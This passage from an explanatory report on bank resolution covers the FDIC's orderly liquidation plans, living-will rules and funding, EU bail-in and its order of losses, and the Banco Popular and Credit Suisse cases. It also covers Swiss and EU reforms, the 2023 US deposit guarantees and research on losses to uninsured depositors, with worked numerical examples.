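- make unsecured creditors bear losses in their legal order
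- remove the managers and directors responsible for the failure
- refrain from taking a shareholding in the company

Shareholders therefore rank last regardless of who caused the failure, but managers lose their jobs under this rule only if they were responsible for it. The FDIC expects to keep most managers and employees because it needs people who know the business. It can also reclaim up to two years' pay, or more in cases of fraud, from senior executives and directors who were substantially responsible for the failure. Pay that the company still owes senior executives and directors ranks below all other creditors' claims.

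Much of the business may survive, despite the word "liquidation". The FDIC says the successor should be smaller, and simple enough to go through an ordinary bankruptcy if it also fails. That would mean selling or closing some businesses and possibly splitting up others.

### Debt that can absorb losses

The bondholders' 11 could protect the bank's customers only because the parent had already borrowed it as long-term, unsecured debt. A Federal Reserve rule that took effect in 2017 requires the parents of the eight largest groups to keep a minimum amount of this loss-absorbing debt. Its holders cannot demand early repayment when they hear bad news, so it is much less prone to runs than deposits are. The issuer must warn buyers that they may lose money in a resolution.

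To keep the parent's finances simple, the same rule bars it from borrowing short-term from outsiders and restricts its derivatives. The rule caps most of its other unsecured debts at a total of 5 percent of its loss-absorbing capacity, so a receivership would have few creditors besides bondholders. Regulators also limit how many of the parent's bonds other giant banks can hold, because one bank's failure could otherwise weaken the rest.

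Title II deals with the Lehman problem by barring trading partners from ending their derivatives contracts for one business day, which gives the FDIC time to move them to the bridge company. In 2017, regulators also made the largest banks write similar delays into the contracts themselves. The contractual delays apply in an ordinary bankruptcy and to contracts under foreign law, where the Title II delay might not hold.

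### Living wills

Title I of the Dodd-Frank Act requires the largest bank holding companies to file resolution plans, known as living wills. The eight largest file every two years. Each plan must show how the company could go through an ordinary bankruptcy without seriously harming the financial system. All eight plan to put only the parent into bankruptcy. Much of their preparation would therefore also help the FDIC in a Title II receivership.

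While preparing these plans, the companies have reduced their number of legal entities and set triggers for directors to consider bankruptcy while there is still cash. They have also placed money in important subsidiaries. Regulators recommend that subsidiaries providing essential services hold enough to run for six months without help from the parent. If a company fails to fix serious problems with its plan, regulators can restrict its growth or make it sell businesses.

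The FDIC's *Agencies Publish Resolution Plan Feedback Letters* (2026) reported that the FDIC and the Federal Reserve had found no shortcomings in the eight groups' 2025 plans. It also reported that Bank of America, Goldman Sachs, JPMorgan Chase and Citigroup had fixed the weaknesses related to derivatives that the regulators had found in their 2023 plans. None of these plans has been used in an actual failure.

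### Regulators cut the paperwork

Large banks also file plans for the bank itself, to help the FDIC prepare for an ordinary bank receivership. Freshfields' *FDIC Proposes Sweeping Changes to Bank Resolution Planning Requirements* (2026) traces how the rules for these plans have changed with each administration. The FDIC introduced them in 2012, suspended filing during the first Trump administration, and tightened the rules in June 2024 after the bank failures of 2023. In April 2025, it stopped requiring some banks to describe a detailed failure scenario or estimate what their business would be worth.

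In June 2026, the FDIC's board voted unanimously for a proposal that would go much further, as ABA Banking Journal's *FDIC seeks to ease large bank resolution planning requirements* (2026) reported. It would:

- exempt banks with assets between $50 billion and $100 billion, which are 16 of the 48 banks now covered
- remove more than half of the required content, including the failure scenarios and resolution strategies
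- end the FDIC's tests of banks' capabilities and its rulings on whether their plans are credible
- abolish the public versions of the plans and the requirement for board approval

Banks would have to supply more detail on some practical matters, such as their computer systems and types of deposit. Under a companion proposal, they could earn a small discount on their insurance premiums by passing a voluntary test of the online data room that bidders would use. Comments on both were due by August 31. The FDIC has excused every covered bank from filing in October 2026 and in 2027.

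FDIC chairman Travis Hill doubts that long accounts of hypothetical failures are useful, and wants banks to supply information the agency could use in a real failure. In American Banker's *FDIC narrows bank resolution plan requirements*, he also argued that the 2023 failures showed how costly and damaging a bridge bank can be. The FDIC's previous leadership responded to those failures by demanding more planning.

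The FDIC estimates that the proposal would save $67.8 million, about 0.4 percent of what First Republic's failure cost the insurance fund. If the sections to be cut would help in a failure, which Hill doubts, fuller plans could pay for themselves by making one such failure slightly cheaper.

The proposal does not change the parents' living wills, but regulators may change those later. In *Statement by Chairman Travis Hill on Title I Feedback Letters*, from May 2026, Hill said he expected to reconsider parts of the living-will process with the Federal Reserve and to drop requirements whose benefits did not justify the burden. In January, Jonathan Gould, who regulates national banks as Comptroller of the Currency and sits on the FDIC's board, had called for a broader rethink. This could include ending the requirement to file living wills with the FDIC, according to the legal reporter Jon Hill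 (2026) in *OCC's Gould Takes Aim At Resolution Planning 'Industry'*.

Cuts to the living wills could directly affect Title II. In 2024, the FDIC said living wills gave regulators information they could not get elsewhere about connections between and within companies. It also planned to start from the estimates companies made for their living wills when working out how much cash a receivership would need.

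### Where the cash would come from

Arthur Wilmarth, a scholar of banking law, argues that the FDIC's plan has a basic funding problem. Writing off the parent's bonds reduces its debts but brings in no money to run the subsidiaries. In the example, the bank's equity rises from -2 to 7, but it receives only 3 in cash. If customers withdrew 10 the following week, the bank might have to borrow or sell loans quickly.

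The FDIC accepts that a group may need cash as well as capital. It expects the usual lenders to keep lending once the group has equity again, and the largest groups have already set some cash aside. If that is not enough, the FDIC can borrow from the Treasury through the Orderly Liquidation Fund, or guarantee private loans, backed by its right to borrow. The money is meant to cover temporary cash shortages, not losses.

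The U.S. Code limits this borrowing. For the first 30 days, or until it has valued the group's assets if that is sooner, the FDIC can borrow no more than 10 percent of the total assets shown in the group's latest accounts. After that, the limit is 90 percent of the fair value of the assets available for repayment. The group in the example had assets of 104 before its loss, counting the bank's assets and the parent's cash, so the FDIC could borrow 10.4 at first, just enough to cover withdrawals of 10. Later it could borrow up to about 83, if all the remaining assets of 92 were available for repayment.

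The Treasury Secretary must approve a liquidation plan before the FDIC can use the fund. For the FDIC to borrow under the higher limit, it and the Secretary must also agree on a repayment schedule. The interest rate includes a surcharge that makes the loan more expensive than average corporate borrowing, which gives the bridge company a reason to find private lenders.

If the group cannot repay the whole loan, the FDIC recovers the money in a fixed order:

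1. It uses the proceeds of the receivership. Only the receiver's own expenses rank ahead of debts to the government.
2. It reclaims extra money from creditors who received more than the liquidation alone would have paid them. It cannot reclaim payments that were needed to keep essential operations going.
3. It charges other financial companies, mainly those with assets of at least $50 billion. Larger and riskier companies pay higher rates.

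If the FDIC had paid a supplier 90 on a claim of 100, when the liquidation would have yielded only 60, it could reclaim 30, unless the payment had kept an essential service running. Reclaiming such payments would probably raise little, because the FDIC has barred itself from making extra payments to shareholders and long-term bondholders, and many of the creditors it might still favour would be providing essential services. The industry would therefore have to cover most of any shortfall, normally within five years. The FDIC can extend that period, with the Secretary's approval, to avoid serious harm to the financial system.

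Wilmarth objects that the fund starts with a balance of zero. During the debate over the Dodd-Frank Act, large banks defeated proposals to make them pay into the fund in advance. A failed company will therefore have contributed nothing, and its surviving competitors may have to pay for its failure. Wilmarth also thinks officials will avoid Title II because borrowing from the Treasury in a crisis is politically risky.

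The FDIC responds that it can draw on the Treasury from the first day, and that the group's assets and the industry levy protect taxpayers from any loss. This is a reasonable reply to the claim that there would be no cash. For a group with assets of $3 trillion, the FDIC could initially draw up to $300 billion, more than twice what its deposit insurance fund held at the end of 2024. Even a large prepaid fund might not be enough for a failure on that scale.

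But the reply does not address the risk that officials would hesitate to borrow for political reasons. The plan could then fail, because private lenders may return only if they trust the Treasury's backing. Advance payments would also make each bank contribute to the cost of its own possible failure, which a levy on the survivors cannot do.

### An unused power

The FDIC had never used the orderly liquidation authority when it published its plans in April 2024, and there appears to be no record of its use since. According to ABA Banking Journal (2024), Martin Gruenberg, then the FDIC's chairman, conceded that people would doubt that a giant US bank could be resolved in an orderly way until it had been done.

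Wilmarth considers Silicon Valley Bank a missed opportunity to use Title II. In March 2023, the FDIC took over the bank, while its parent went through a separate bankruptcy that the parent's creditors controlled. Under Title II, he argues, the FDIC could have sold the parent's valuable securities and venture capital businesses, and would have avoided the parent's claim to the $1.9 billion it had deposited at the bank. The FDIC generally believes separate proceedings work best for regional groups, because nearly all their business is in the bank. Title II was not an option for Signature Bank or First Republic, which had no parent companies.

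The agency may also have been poorly prepared. *The FDIC's Orderly Liquidation Authority*, a report by the FDIC's Office of Inspector General, found that more than 12 years after the Dodd-Frank Act, the agency had not focused consistently on the programme. It had not finished its detailed procedures, needed more staff, and had not worked out how to adapt its plans to companies other than bank holding companies. It also had no documented plan for several large companies failing at once, even though several had failed or nearly failed in the crisis that led to the Act. The FDIC accepted all 17 of the inspector general's recommendations and planned to carry them out by the end of 2025.

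## Bail-in: writing off shares and converting debt

A bail-in lets an authority keep a failing bank open without finding a buyer or moving the business to another company. Some of the bank's lenders may become its owners, as they would under the FDIC's plan for a US parent company. Unlike that plan, a bail-in does not put the bank into receivership first.

### From a loss to new owners

Suppose the example bank again has assets of 100, deposits of 80, bonds of 12 and equity of 8, but its bonds are now of three kinds:

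- Senior bonds of 8 rank just below deposits.
- Tier 2 bonds of 2 rank below the senior bonds and have a fixed repayment date.
- Additional Tier 1 (AT1) bonds of 2 rank just above the shares and have no repayment date. Their terms allow the bank to write them off or convert them into shares in a crisis.

Loans worth 10 then go bad. An independent valuer estimates that the assets are now worth 90, so the authority has to write off 10. It cancels the shares, which covers 8 of the loss, and writes off the AT1 bonds, which covers the other 2.

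The bank's assets now equal its debts, so it has no equity and the next bad loan would make it insolvent. To reopen the bank with equity of 6, the authority has to turn another 6 of debt into shares. It converts all the Tier 2 bonds and half of the senior bonds.

| | Before the loss | After the write-off | After the conversion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Assets | 100 | 90 | 90 |
| Deposits | 80 | 80 | 80 |
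| Senior bonds | 8 | 8 | 4 |
| Tier 2 bonds | 2 | 2 | 0 |
| AT1 bonds | 2 | 0 | 0 |
| Equity | 8 | 0 | 6 |

If each class receives shares in proportion to the debt it gave up, the former Tier 2 holders own a third of the bank and the senior bondholders own two thirds. The authority can instead give senior bondholders more shares per euro, because their claims ranked higher. The old shareholders and the AT1 holders own nothing. Under European Union rules, the bank's managers, who are usually new, then have a month to submit a plan for fixing the business.

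The outcome depends heavily on the valuation. If the loans had really lost 13, the bank would reopen with equity of 3, and its new owners might soon face another failure. EU law allows an authority to act on a provisional valuation when time is short, as long as the valuation includes a buffer for further losses. If a fuller valuation later shows that the authority wrote off too much, the authority can restore part of the creditors' claims.

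Like the FDIC's plan for parent companies, a bail-in also brings in no cash to pay customers who want to leave.

### The European order of losses

Under the EU's Bank Recovery and Resolution Directive of 2014, an authority can resolve a bank when it is failing or likely to fail, no private solution would save it in time, and resolution is in the public interest. The Single Resolution Board, an EU agency, makes this decision for the largest banks in the euro area, and national authorities carry it out.

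The authority has to use up each class of claims before it moves to the next:

1. Ordinary shares and retained profits
2. AT1 bonds
3. Tier 2 bonds
4. Other subordinated debt
5. Senior bonds whose terms place them below the bank's other ordinary debts
6. Other ordinary debts, including most older senior bonds and, in some countries, large companies' uninsured deposits
7. Uninsured deposits of households and small businesses

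Depositors lose none of their insured money, up to €100,000 per person at each bank. If losses would otherwise reach those deposits, the national deposit guarantee scheme pays.

The directive excludes some other debts as well, mostly because the bank could not operate without the people it owes:

- secured debts, up to the value of the collateral
- money and securities that the bank holds for clients
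- loans from other banks for less than seven days
- wages and pensions, but not bonuses
- bills from suppliers of essential services
- some taxes and contributions to deposit insurance

This list protects depositors and people who keep the bank running, but it does not include damages the bank owes to people it has harmed. A person with an unsecured court award would normally be an ordinary creditor, so the authority could write off the award alongside senior bonds.

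In exceptional circumstances, an authority can exclude further debts from bail-in. It might do so if it could not convert them in time, or if writing them off would spread panic to other banks. The remaining creditors may then have to bear more of the losses, or the resolution fund may have to pay.

### What investors must pay before the fund does

Banks in the euro area have paid about €80 billion into the Single Resolution Fund. The authority can use this money to fill a gap in a failing bank's capital only after shareholders and creditors have contributed at least 8 percent of the bank's total liabilities and capital, by bearing losses or by having their claims converted into shares. The fund can then normally add no more than 5 percent of that same total.

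The example bank's investors easily meet the requirement, because they lose 10 in the write-off and convert another 6, a total of 16 percent of the original balance sheet. EU authorities require banks to issue a minimum amount of loss-absorbing debt in advance so that there is debt to convert. US regulators impose a similar requirement on the parent companies of the largest banking groups.

Smaller banks have often issued few bonds that could be converted. Suppose a savings bank has assets of 100, equity of 5, insured deposits of 75 and uninsured deposits of 20. It loses 5, which wipes out its shareholders, and it needs another 5 to reopen safely. The fund cannot contribute until shareholders and creditors have contributed 8. The shareholders have contributed 5, so the other 3 has to come from the uninsured depositors, who would become part-owners of a failed bank. The fund could then pay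 the last 2.

The threshold makes investors bear most of the cost at a bank with plenty of bonds, but at a bank without them it can push losses onto customers whose accounts hold money for payroll or a house purchase, even when the fund has ample money.

### No creditor worse off

An authority that can rewrite a bank's debts over a weekend could easily treat some creditors unfairly. EU law therefore guarantees that no shareholder or creditor loses more in resolution than in an ordinary insolvency. After the resolution, an independent valuer estimates what each class would have received if the bank had entered insolvency on the same day, without any public aid. If a class received less than this estimate, the resolution fund pays the difference.

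Suppose the example bank's assets had fallen to 84. After the authority writes off everything below the senior class, the bank still owes 88, so the senior creditors must bear a loss of 4. The bank owes them 8 in total, half to bondholders and half to a company that processes its payments. The authority spares the payments company to keep the bank open, so the bondholders lose all 4 that they are owed.

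If the assets had also fetched 84 in an insolvency, the two would each have received 2 after depositors were paid, so the fund would owe the bondholders 2. But an insolvent bank often has to sell in a hurry. If the assets had fetched only 80, all of it would have gone to depositors. The bondholders would have received nothing, so the fund would owe them nothing.

Compensation therefore depends on an estimate of what creditors would have received in a liquidation that never happened. The lower that estimate, the more freedom the authority had to favour one creditor over another.

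### Banco Popular

Banco Popular, then Spain's sixth-largest bank, had billions of euros in bad property loans. Depositors withdrew so much money in the spring of 2017 that on June 6 the European Central Bank found that Popular would soon be unable to pay its debts. The Single Resolution Board arranged its sale overnight to Santander, a larger Spanish bank, and Popular's branches opened as usual on June 7.

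The accountancy firm Deloitte had only days to value the bank. Its best estimate was that Banco Popular was worth minus €2 billion, within a range from minus €8.2 billion to plus €1.3 billion. The Board then combined a write-off with a sale:

| Claim | Amount | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary shares | €2.1 billion at face value, about €1.3 billion on the stock market | Cancelled |
| AT1 bonds | €1.35 billion | Converted into shares, which the Board cancelled at once |
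| Tier 2 bonds | €0.68 billion | Converted into shares, which Santander bought for €1 in total |
| Senior bonds and all deposits | Unchanged | Remained debts of the bank under its new owner |

Losses fell in the intended order. In theory, the Tier 2 holders did better than the AT1 holders because they had something to sell, but they had to share a single euro. No depositors lost money, even on balances above the insurance limit. Neither taxpayers nor the resolution fund contributed, because Santander raised about €7 billion from its own shareholders to support the purchase.

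Many investors sued. Some argued that the bank had been solvent and had only run out of cash, which was possible if Deloitte's most favourable figure was right. The EU's General Court dismissed the five lead cases against the resolution in June 2022. The Court of Justice, the EU's highest court, ruled in 2024 that investors could challenge only the European Commission's approval of the scheme, not the Board's scheme itself, and dismissed further appeals that October.

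The claims for compensation also failed. Deloitte, which also carried out the later valuation, modelled liquidations lasting 18 months, three years and seven years, and found that the shareholders and the holders of AT1 and Tier 2 bonds would have recovered nothing in any of them. The Board refused compensation in March 2020, and the General Court upheld the refusal in November 2023. Investors had objected that Deloitte could not independently assess a resolution based on its own earlier work. The court rejected this argument, although using a second firm would have made the result easier to trust.

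Investors who bought shares in Banco Popular's €2.5 billion share sale, a year before the bank failed, said that the prospectus had misled them. In May 2022, the Court of Justice ruled that they could not bring such claims against Santander after the resolution had wiped out their shares. Otherwise, former shareholders could have recovered their losses as creditors. Santander had already offered small investors up to €980 million in special bonds if they agreed not to sue, largely to keep them as customers.

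The ruling protects the order in which losses fall, but it also means a bail-in can end a claim based on the bank's own wrongdoing. This makes buyers more likely to come forward, because they know which old claims they will not have to pay.

### Credit Suisse

On March 19, 2023, Swiss authorities departed from the usual order of losses. The regulator, FINMA, told Credit Suisse to write off all its AT1 bonds, with a face value of about CHF 16.5 billion, as part of an emergency takeover by UBS. The shareholders, who rank below those bonds in an insolvency, received UBS shares worth about CHF 3 billion.

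The shareholders still did badly, as UBS paid CHF 0.76 a share, compared with a market price of CHF 1.86 two days earlier. But if the CHF 3 billion had gone to the bondholders, they would have recovered about 18 percent of their money instead of nothing. The next day, EU banking authorities publicly assured investors that they would write off AT1 bonds only after shareholders had absorbed their full losses.

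The Swiss could treat the two groups this way because they did not put Credit Suisse into resolution. The bonds' terms allowed the bank to cancel them, without cancelling its shares, if a "viability event" occurred. The main dispute in court later became whether such an event had occurred.

Switzerland had a resolution plan. Zhang (2026) points out in *Too Scared to Use* that FINMA had approved the bank's emergency plans about a year earlier and described them as ready to implement, though some work on valuations and restructuring remained. The plan resembled the FDIC's single point of entry, with losses falling on the parent company's investors. The Financial Stability Board, an international body that coordinates financial regulation, later found that the authorities could have carried it out.

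They preferred the merger because it offered immediate certainty. According to the Financial Stability Board's review, which Zhang quotes, they had several worries about a bail-in:

- Losses for shareholders and bondholders might spread trouble to other banks.
- Customers and markets might not trust a recapitalised Credit Suisse that stood alone.
- Something could go wrong in the mechanics of cancelling and converting so many securities.

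The worry about trust seems the most serious. Credit Suisse still met its capital requirements while customers were withdrawing their money. Converting its bonds would have added equity, which was not its immediate need, and customers might have kept leaving. A takeover by a stronger bank gave them a reason to stay.

UBS was reluctant to merge with Credit Suisse and could set terms. By Zhang's account, the Swiss National Bank provided $108 billion in liquidity, and the government promised to cover up to about $10 billion of losses on certain Credit Suisse assets. The authorities also denied shareholders a vote and set aside competition law. The public took a large risk but lost nothing on the loss guarantee, which UBS gave up in August 2023 without having claimed on it.

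Zhang, who teaches law at the University of Michigan, thinks the authorities were too scared to try an untested method in a panic. He considers Credit Suisse a good candidate for resolution, because its problems were largely its own. But he notes that the collapse of Silicon Valley Bank had set off the run, so officials had some reason that weekend to fear for other banks. The merger has made a future resolution harder, because UBS's balance sheet is now about twice the size of the Swiss economy and no Swiss bank is large enough to take it over.

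### The bondholders go to court

About 3,000 investors challenged the write-off. On October 1, 2025, the Swiss Federal Administrative Court revoked FINMA's order in a lead case. The court's *Press release regarding judgment B-2334/2023* (2025) gives its reasons.

The court held that no viability event had occurred. Credit Suisse had enough capital, and the state's support gave it cash without directly adding to its equity. FINMA therefore could not rely on the contract and needed clear authority in law to take the bondholders' property. The banking statutes it had cited were too vague. The government had also given FINMA an explicit power to order write-offs, through an emergency ordinance amended on the day FINMA used that power. The court found that provision unconstitutional on several grounds, including the protection of property.

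The ruling did not give the bondholders their money back, because the court left open whether to reverse the write-off itself. FINMA (2025) announced an appeal to the Federal Supreme Court. The Federal Administrative Court suspended all the other cases until the Supreme Court decides (*Suspension of AT1 cases*, 2025). The appeal was still pending in late October 2026, according to Bilanz's *Bundesgericht stützt Streichung der CS-Boni* (2026).

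Nobody has settled who would pay if the bondholders win. In Insurance Journal's *Credit Suisse Bondholders Given Fresh Hope by Swiss Court Ruling* (2025), Mark Lieb, the founder of an American investment firm, doubted that either UBS or Swiss taxpayers would. Switzerland has no equivalent of the EU's resolution fund, which pays any compensation owed under the no-creditor-worse-off rule.

Courts have sided with the Swiss government in other cases. The Swiss Supreme Court upheld the use of emergency powers in the rescue (Feller and Frey, 2026, *Swiss Supreme Court dismisses another state liability claim after Credit Suisse–UBS merger*). In July 2026, a US appeals court rejected a suit by bondholders against Switzerland because it found that the country had acted as a regulator, not as a private market participant (Corriere del Ticino, 2026, *AT1 Credit Suisse, respinto negli USA il ricorso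 contro la Confederazione*).

In October 2026, the Supreme Court also approved the cancellation of bonuses for Credit Suisse's top three levels of management (*Bonuses for Former CS Executives Were Rightly Cut*, 2026). The lower court had said that the government could only suspend the bonuses temporarily, but the Supreme Court found that reading of the law too narrow, according to Bilanz. Bilanz's commentator saw the ruling as encouraging for the government in the bond case. It may not help much there, because the bonus case concerned pay at a bank that had received state aid, whereas the bondholders are outside investors who rely on a contract and on their property rights.

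### Switzerland asks UBS for more capital

Swiss lawmakers have since concentrated on making UBS less likely to need a rescue. Their main proposal concerns Swiss banks' foreign subsidiaries. The Federal Council (2025), the Swiss government, explained that a parent bank currently has to back its investments in these subsidiaries only partly with capital, so a fall in their value can reduce the capital that protects the rest of the group.

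Suppose a Swiss parent bank values a foreign subsidiary at 20 and has backed it with 12 of equity. If the subsidiary becomes worthless, the parent loses 20, and 8 of that has to come out of the equity it holds against its other risks. With 90 percent backing, only 2 would have to come out of that equity, and the parent could sell a subsidiary at a loss in a crisis without becoming insolvent.

The government wanted full backing. The Federal Council's *Too-big-to-fail regulations* (2026) presented a bill to that effect in April, after it had proposed a phase-in over seven years. Parliament has been softening it:

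- In September, the upper house voted 29 to 16 for 90 percent (trend.at's *UBS-Niederlage in Kapitalstreit in Schweizer Parlament* (2026)).
- On November 24, the lower house's economic committee chose the same figure by 13 votes to 12, as Colliander (2026), in *Bakslag för UBS*, reported. A large minority wanted 80 percent.
- The full lower house is due to vote in December. If it chooses another figure, the bill returns to the upper house and the decision will slip into 2027.

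UBS calculates that 90 percent backing would require about $16 billion in additional capital, and calls the rules excessive. Its shareholders would bear most of the cost, since equity is more expensive than debt. One shareholder, Artisan Partners, has urged the bank to leave Switzerland. The Social Democrats have hinted at a referendum if parliament weakens the rules. According to Colliander, the committee also asked the government to examine another way of valuing the subsidiaries, which could reduce the capital UBS needs.

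More equity protects bondholders, depositors and taxpayers because it absorbs losses before any authority has to act. Rules are still needed for what happens when the equity runs out. An August 2026 proposal, listed in the Federal Department of Finance's *Too Big To Fail*, would strengthen the role of AT1 bonds while a bank is still operating. If it gave the authorities a clear legal power to write off those bonds early, it could prevent another dispute like the one over Credit Suisse.

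Cash also remains a weak point. FINMA has approved UBS's recovery plan for the first time since the takeover and thinks the bank could be restructured in a crisis, but only if the state guarantees its access to cash, according to finews.ch's *Finma hält UBS im Krisenfall für sanierungsfähig* (2026). The plan would therefore need the government's support even if investors bore all of UBS's losses.

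### New money for small banks in the EU and Britain

The EU and the United Kingdom have worked on the problem of banks too small to have issued many bonds. Both want deposit insurers to help pay for resolving these banks, so that customers with deposits above the insurance limit do not have to.

The European Commission proposed its reform of crisis management and deposit insurance in April 2023. Negotiators for the Parliament and the member states reached a political agreement in June 2025. Authorities could use the new powers only after formal adoption and changes to national law.

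Under the agreement, money from a national deposit guarantee scheme can count towards the 8 percent when an authority sells a small or medium-sized bank, though shareholders and bondholders still lose first. For the savings bank, the scheme could supply the 3 that would otherwise come from uninsured depositors, and the resolution fund could then add the last 2.

Britain's Bank Resolution (Recapitalisation) Act became law in May 2025. It lets the Bank of England require the Financial Services Compensation Scheme, which insures British deposits, to pay to recapitalise a failing bank that the Bank of England is selling or has moved to a bridge bank. The government designed the Act for small banks after HSBC bought the British arm of Silicon Valley Bank for £1 in March 2023. If no bank had been willing to put its own capital into that business, the authorities would have had few good choices.

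| Who covers the savings bank's loss of 5 and its need for 5 in new capital | Shareholders | Uninsured depositors | Deposit insurer | Resolution fund |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU rules before the reform | 5 | 3 | 0 | 2 |
| EU reform | 5 | 0 | 3 | 2 |
| British Act | 5 | 0 | 5 | 0 |

The EU figures assume that the deposit guarantee scheme may pay its full share. Normally, the scheme cannot spend more on a resolution than it would have lost by letting the bank fail, paying the insured depositors and recovering what it could from the bank's remaining assets. If insured deposits rank first and the savings bank's assets would fetch 80 in a liquidation, the scheme would recover its entire 75 and lose nothing, so the limit could stop it from paying the 3. The reform's usefulness therefore depends heavily on how the scheme calculates that loss and on where insured deposits rank.

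Uninsured depositors gain the most from both reforms, so they have less reason to check whether their bank is sound. Other banks pay for this protection. In the EU, they have financed the guarantee schemes and the resolution fund largely in advance. In Britain, the compensation scheme recovers what it spends through later levies on the industry, so a failed bank may have paid little towards its own rescue.

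## Whether authorities keep to the rules when a bank fails

Under bank resolution rules, shareholders should lose first, and creditors without legal protection should bear any remaining loss. In the United States, authorities have followed the first rule much more consistently than the second. Since 2008, depositors with balances above the insurance limit have nearly always recovered everything, in both quiet years and the panic of March 2023.

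### Silicon Valley Bank and Signature Bank

Silicon Valley Bank, which served technology companies, had more than 40 percent of its assets in securities it planned to hold until they matured, such as long-term US government bonds. Such bonds lose value when interest rates rise. A seven-year bond that pays 0.5 percent loses more than a fifth of its value if new bonds pay 4.5 percent. On Wednesday, March 8, 2023, after a series of rate rises, the bank announced that it needed new capital to cover billions of dollars in losses. Customers rushed to withdraw their money. California's regulator closed the bank that Friday, and Signature Bank in New York failed over the same weekend.

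According to the Texas Bankers Association's *FDIC releases analysis of 2023 bank failures* (2026), 94 percent of deposits at Silicon Valley Bank and nearly three quarters of those at Signature were uninsured, and both banks depended heavily on a few large depositors. Under the ordinary rules, uninsured customers would have waited for dividends from the receivership and probably lost part of their money. Instead, the authorities announced on Sunday evening that they would protect every deposit at both banks.

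The protection went no further. Shareholders and bondholders received no help, and the FDIC later sued Silicon Valley Bank's former leaders.

At the end of 2022, the two banks held about $231 billion in uninsured deposits. The Congressional Research Service's *Bank Failures* (2026), a briefing for members of Congress, puts the cost of guaranteeing them at $16.7 billion, about 7 percent of that amount. Without the guarantee, customers who still had uninsured deposits when the banks closed would have lost a larger share, because others had already withdrawn their money.

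Other banks, 110 in all, are paying this bill through a special levy. The FDIC's *Special Assessment Pursuant to Systemic Risk Determination* set the quarterly rate at 0.0336 percent of each bank's uninsured deposits at the end of 2022, excluding the first $5 billion. A bank with $15 billion in uninsured deposits therefore pays about $3.4 million a quarter.

The FDIC has changed its estimate of the loss several times, from $16.3 billion in November 2023 to $19.2 billion as of March 2024 and $16.7 billion by September 2025. To avoid collecting too much, it lowered the rate for the eighth quarter to 0.0297 percent in its *Special Assessment Collection*. If the final losses exceed the amount collected, the FDIC will charge the banks again.

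The levy makes surviving banks pay for protection that Silicon Valley Bank's customers received but the bank never paid for. If the law had insured all deposits, the bank would have helped build a larger fund before it failed. The FDIC did have to consider who benefited from the guarantee, though, and banks with many uninsured deposits were most at risk from a wider run.

### Setting the least-cost test aside

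The authorities acted under the systemic risk exception, which allows the FDIC to spend more than the least-cost test permits. Like a Title II receivership, using the exception normally requires approval from the FDIC's board, the Federal Reserve Board and the Treasury Secretary. The Secretary has to find that the cheapest resolution would seriously harm the economy or financial stability, and that the FDIC's plan would avoid or reduce that harm.

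Several duties follow the decision:

- The Secretary must document it and notify the responsible congressional committees within three days.
- The FDIC must recover any loss through a special levy on banks.
- The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits the government for Congress, must review it.
- The failed bank's regulator must report to Congress on how it supervised the bank.

Congress added the last duty in 2026, in section 905 of Public Law 119-101, which also widened the GAO's review. A House bill, the *Systemic Risk Authority Transparency Act*, would require the GAO to report within 60 days of a decision and again 180 days later. These duties may make officials more careful, since they will have to explain any supervisory mistakes that led to the failure. But none of them limits how much the FDIC can spend or which creditors it can protect.

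The government has invoked the exception six times, five of them during the financial crisis of 2008–2009.

| Use | What the authorities planned or approved | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Wachovia | Partial guarantee of $312 billion of assets to help Citigroup buy the bank | Wells Fargo bought it without FDIC money |
| Citigroup | Partial guarantee of $306 billion of assets | No payout, and the government received shares and warrants |
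| Bank of America | Partial guarantee of $118 billion of assets | Never completed, and the bank paid a fee to cancel it |
| Temporary Liquidity Guarantee Program | Guarantees for new bank debt and for some business accounts above the insurance limit | A profit on the debt and a loss on the accounts |
| Legacy Loan Program | Partial guarantees for loans bought under a Treasury programme | Never went beyond a pilot |
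| Silicon Valley Bank and Signature Bank | Guarantee of all deposits | Estimated loss of $16.7 billion |

None of the first five uses of the exception involved a bank in receivership. Citigroup stayed open, so its shareholders kept a stake in a bank that officials had feared would fail. The liquidity programme also covered healthy banks. In 2010, Congress limited the exception to banks in receivership, which is why the 2023 rescue could protect Silicon Valley Bank's depositors but not its owners.

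It is harder to judge whether that rescue was necessary. The GAO's *Federal Agency Efforts to Identify and Mitigate Systemic Risk* (2025) found that withdrawals from banks outside the 25 largest slowed in the week after the failures and stabilised the week after that. GAO concluded that the FDIC's actions had probably helped to prevent further instability, but could not tell what would have happened without them. The Federal Reserve launched an emergency lending programme on the same day as the deposit guarantee, so the slowdown can't be credited to the guarantee alone. The two measures did not prevent First Republic from failing seven weeks later.

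The Congressional Research Service also gives the case against the rescue. Two mid-sized banks posed little risk to the economy on their own, and other banks might have withstood the withdrawals. Officials with broad emergency powers may step in before they have to. The rescue may also have taught large depositors to expect help, particularly at banks big enough to worry the government, which would put small banks at a disadvantage.

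### Rescues without an emergency

Uninsured depositors have also escaped losses in hundreds of failures where nobody invoked the exception. In *Why Have Uninsured Depositors Become De Facto Insured?*, Ohlrogge (2025) found that uninsured depositors lost money in 63 percent of bank failures between 1992 and 2007, but in only 6 percent from 2008 onwards. In 539 failures since 2008, the FDIC's fund bore costs of $131 billion, while uninsured depositors lost $190 million in total.

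The main reason is that the FDIC now sells most failed banks whole, with all their deposits. The least-cost test requires the FDIC to choose the cheapest option, and Ohlrogge doubts that a whole-bank sale usually is. In NYU Law's *When banks fail, who really pays?*, he compares a failed bank to a crate of returned goods sold unseen, for which a shopper offers little because much of it may be junk. Selling the good and bad loans separately can raise more, since each can go to the investor who values it most.

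Ohlrogge estimates that the FDIC's fund would have spent at least $45 billion less from 2008 to 2022 if the average cost of a failure had stayed at 10 percent of the bank's assets instead of rising to 18.2 percent. About $4 billion of the extra spending went to uninsured depositors. He attributes the other $41 billion to inefficient sales, so by his account the FDIC could have protected the same depositors for far less.

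Ohlrogge tested whether the financial crisis could instead explain the higher costs, using regressions to compare failures since 2008 with those of 1992–2007. The regressions adjusted for differences in the quality of the banks' assets, their insured and uninsured deposits, and the number of potential buyers. These adjustments widened the gap in costs, but they should have narrowed it if the crisis had raised costs by weakening banks and buyers.

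| Period | Rise in cost compared with 1992–2007 | Rise after adjustments |
|---|---|---|
| 2008–2011 | 8.2 percentage points | 12.6 percentage points |
| 2012–2022 | 8.2 percentage points | 10.9 percentage points |

The gap grew partly because the banks that failed after 2008 had reported more capital, which should have made their failures cheaper. Costs also stayed high long after the crisis, apart from a dip in 2014.

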